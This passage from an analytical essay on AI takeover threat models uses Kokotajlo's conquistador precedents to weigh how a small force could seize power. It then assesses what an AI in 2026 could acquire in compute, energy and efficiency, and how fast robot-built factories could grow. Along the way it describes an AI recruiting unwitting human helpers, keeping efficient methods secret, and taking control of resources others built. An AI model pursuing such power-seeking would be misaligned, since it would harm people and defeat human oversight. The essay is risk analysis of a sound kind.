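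Takahashi allows for an exception in which an agent gets ahead by luck and may use its temporary lead to secure a permanent one before the others recover. His main argument applies best to AI systems competing with one another. A machine that thinks thousands of times faster than a person has much more than a slight edge over people, and it may need only good guesses about them.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

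*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) discusses three cases in which a tiny force beat much larger ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the ruler of the Inca empire with 168 men. Between 1507 and 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the main trading ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with fewer than 2,000 Portuguese. Kokotajlo was answering people who thought that nobody could take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined.

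Readers replied that disease explained much of the Spanish success in the Americas. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, and the army's chain of command had collapsed by the time Cortés returned to besiege the city. The Incas had just fought a civil war, which an epidemic may have helped cause by killing the previous ruler. Kokotajlo accepted that the conquests depended on this kind of disarray, but he thought it was fairly common. Disease also doesn't explain Afonso's victories, because the peoples of Europe and the Indian Ocean had been exposed to many of the same infections. But Afonso took ports, which he could attack from heavily armed ships, rather than large inland empires.

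Allies mattered at least as much. About 98 per cent of Cortés's army were local people, many of them from Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the Aztecs. Cortés joined a local conflict and came out of it in charge, rather than winning a battle while outnumbered a thousand to one. Local forces also helped Pizarro and Afonso. This supports part of Kokotajlo's case, that a small group can use other people's resources to gain power over them. It is also a reason to be careful about relying on "the rest of the world combined", since the rest of the world may not act together.

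However, the three cases are all successes, and counting only successes makes conquest by a small force look much easier than it was. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida, and only four survived to reach Mexico. The conquerors also had ships, horses and reinforcements from overseas, and their enemies knew almost nothing about them. Kokotajlo warned that he wasn't a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read more history and hadn't changed his overall opinion.

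An AI would have to persuade people to help it against other people, as Cortés did. Its helpers might not realise they were helping it, much as the Tlaxcalans who helped Cortés thought they were defeating an old enemy.

### What an AI could acquire in 2026

An AI could use computing power more directly than any other resource, and a few owners have most of it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips. If a country with such large resources can't quickly close the gap, a new AI system on its own would find it much harder, unless it was already running at one of the largest sites.

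Other buyers have already reserved much of what an AI would want to buy. AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of the available capacity for making memory chips, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). Anthropic alone has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or roughly thirteen times its current annual revenue. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, and an AI that wanted to grow quickly would face the same high prices.

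Data centres' use of electricity is growing more slowly still. The International Energy Agency expects it to double worldwide by 2030, or grow about 15 per cent a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). The agency says growth is being slowed by delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment. Planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can support.

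Better software can get more out of the same hardware. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of AI workers the world could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year. Additional hardware accounted for a factor of 2.5, and greater efficiency for a factor of ten. These figures cover all AI systems combined. If the efficient methods spread to everyone, as Hanson would expect, an agent's share of the world's AI workers would depend on its share of the hardware. But an agent that kept its methods to itself could increase its share of the workers without buying more hardware.

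### How fast factories could multiply

An AI that ran short of chips and power might eventually build its own. At the 2011 debate, an audience member objected that mines and factories take a long time to build, however fast their owner thinks. Yudkowsky answered with a story about two aliens watching the first humans. One says these creatures will never amount to much because their brains cannot control ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. People got around this by building their own tools and factories, far faster than evolution had built ribosomes. Yudkowsky expected an AI to get around human industry in a similar way. As the story illustrates, a new kind of agent may not need the old infrastructure, but people took many thousands of years to replace it.

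Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) gives estimates for a possible faster version. At first, AI would direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With current physical technology, the total number of robots and factories might double about once a year. Much later, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

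The yearly doubling is the same growth rate as the slower agent's in the first calculation. If one group owned all the robots and started with 0.1 per cent of the world's resources, it would need more than ten years to catch up with a world that grew by 5 per cent a year. If the machines doubled every month, the group would need about ten months. Dominance within a year would therefore require something close to the very small machines, a much larger starting share, or a way to gain control of what other people have built.

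People might have ten years to respond but less time for each decision, because events could also move faster. Forethought imagines the past century compressed into a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days, would have been over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier. AI advisers could help people decide faster, but elections and court cases would still take as long as they do now.

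New factories would be easy to see. In the early years they would need land, permits, mines and human workers, so governments could slow them by withholding any of these. But governments would have little reason to do so if the factories appeared to be making their countries rich.
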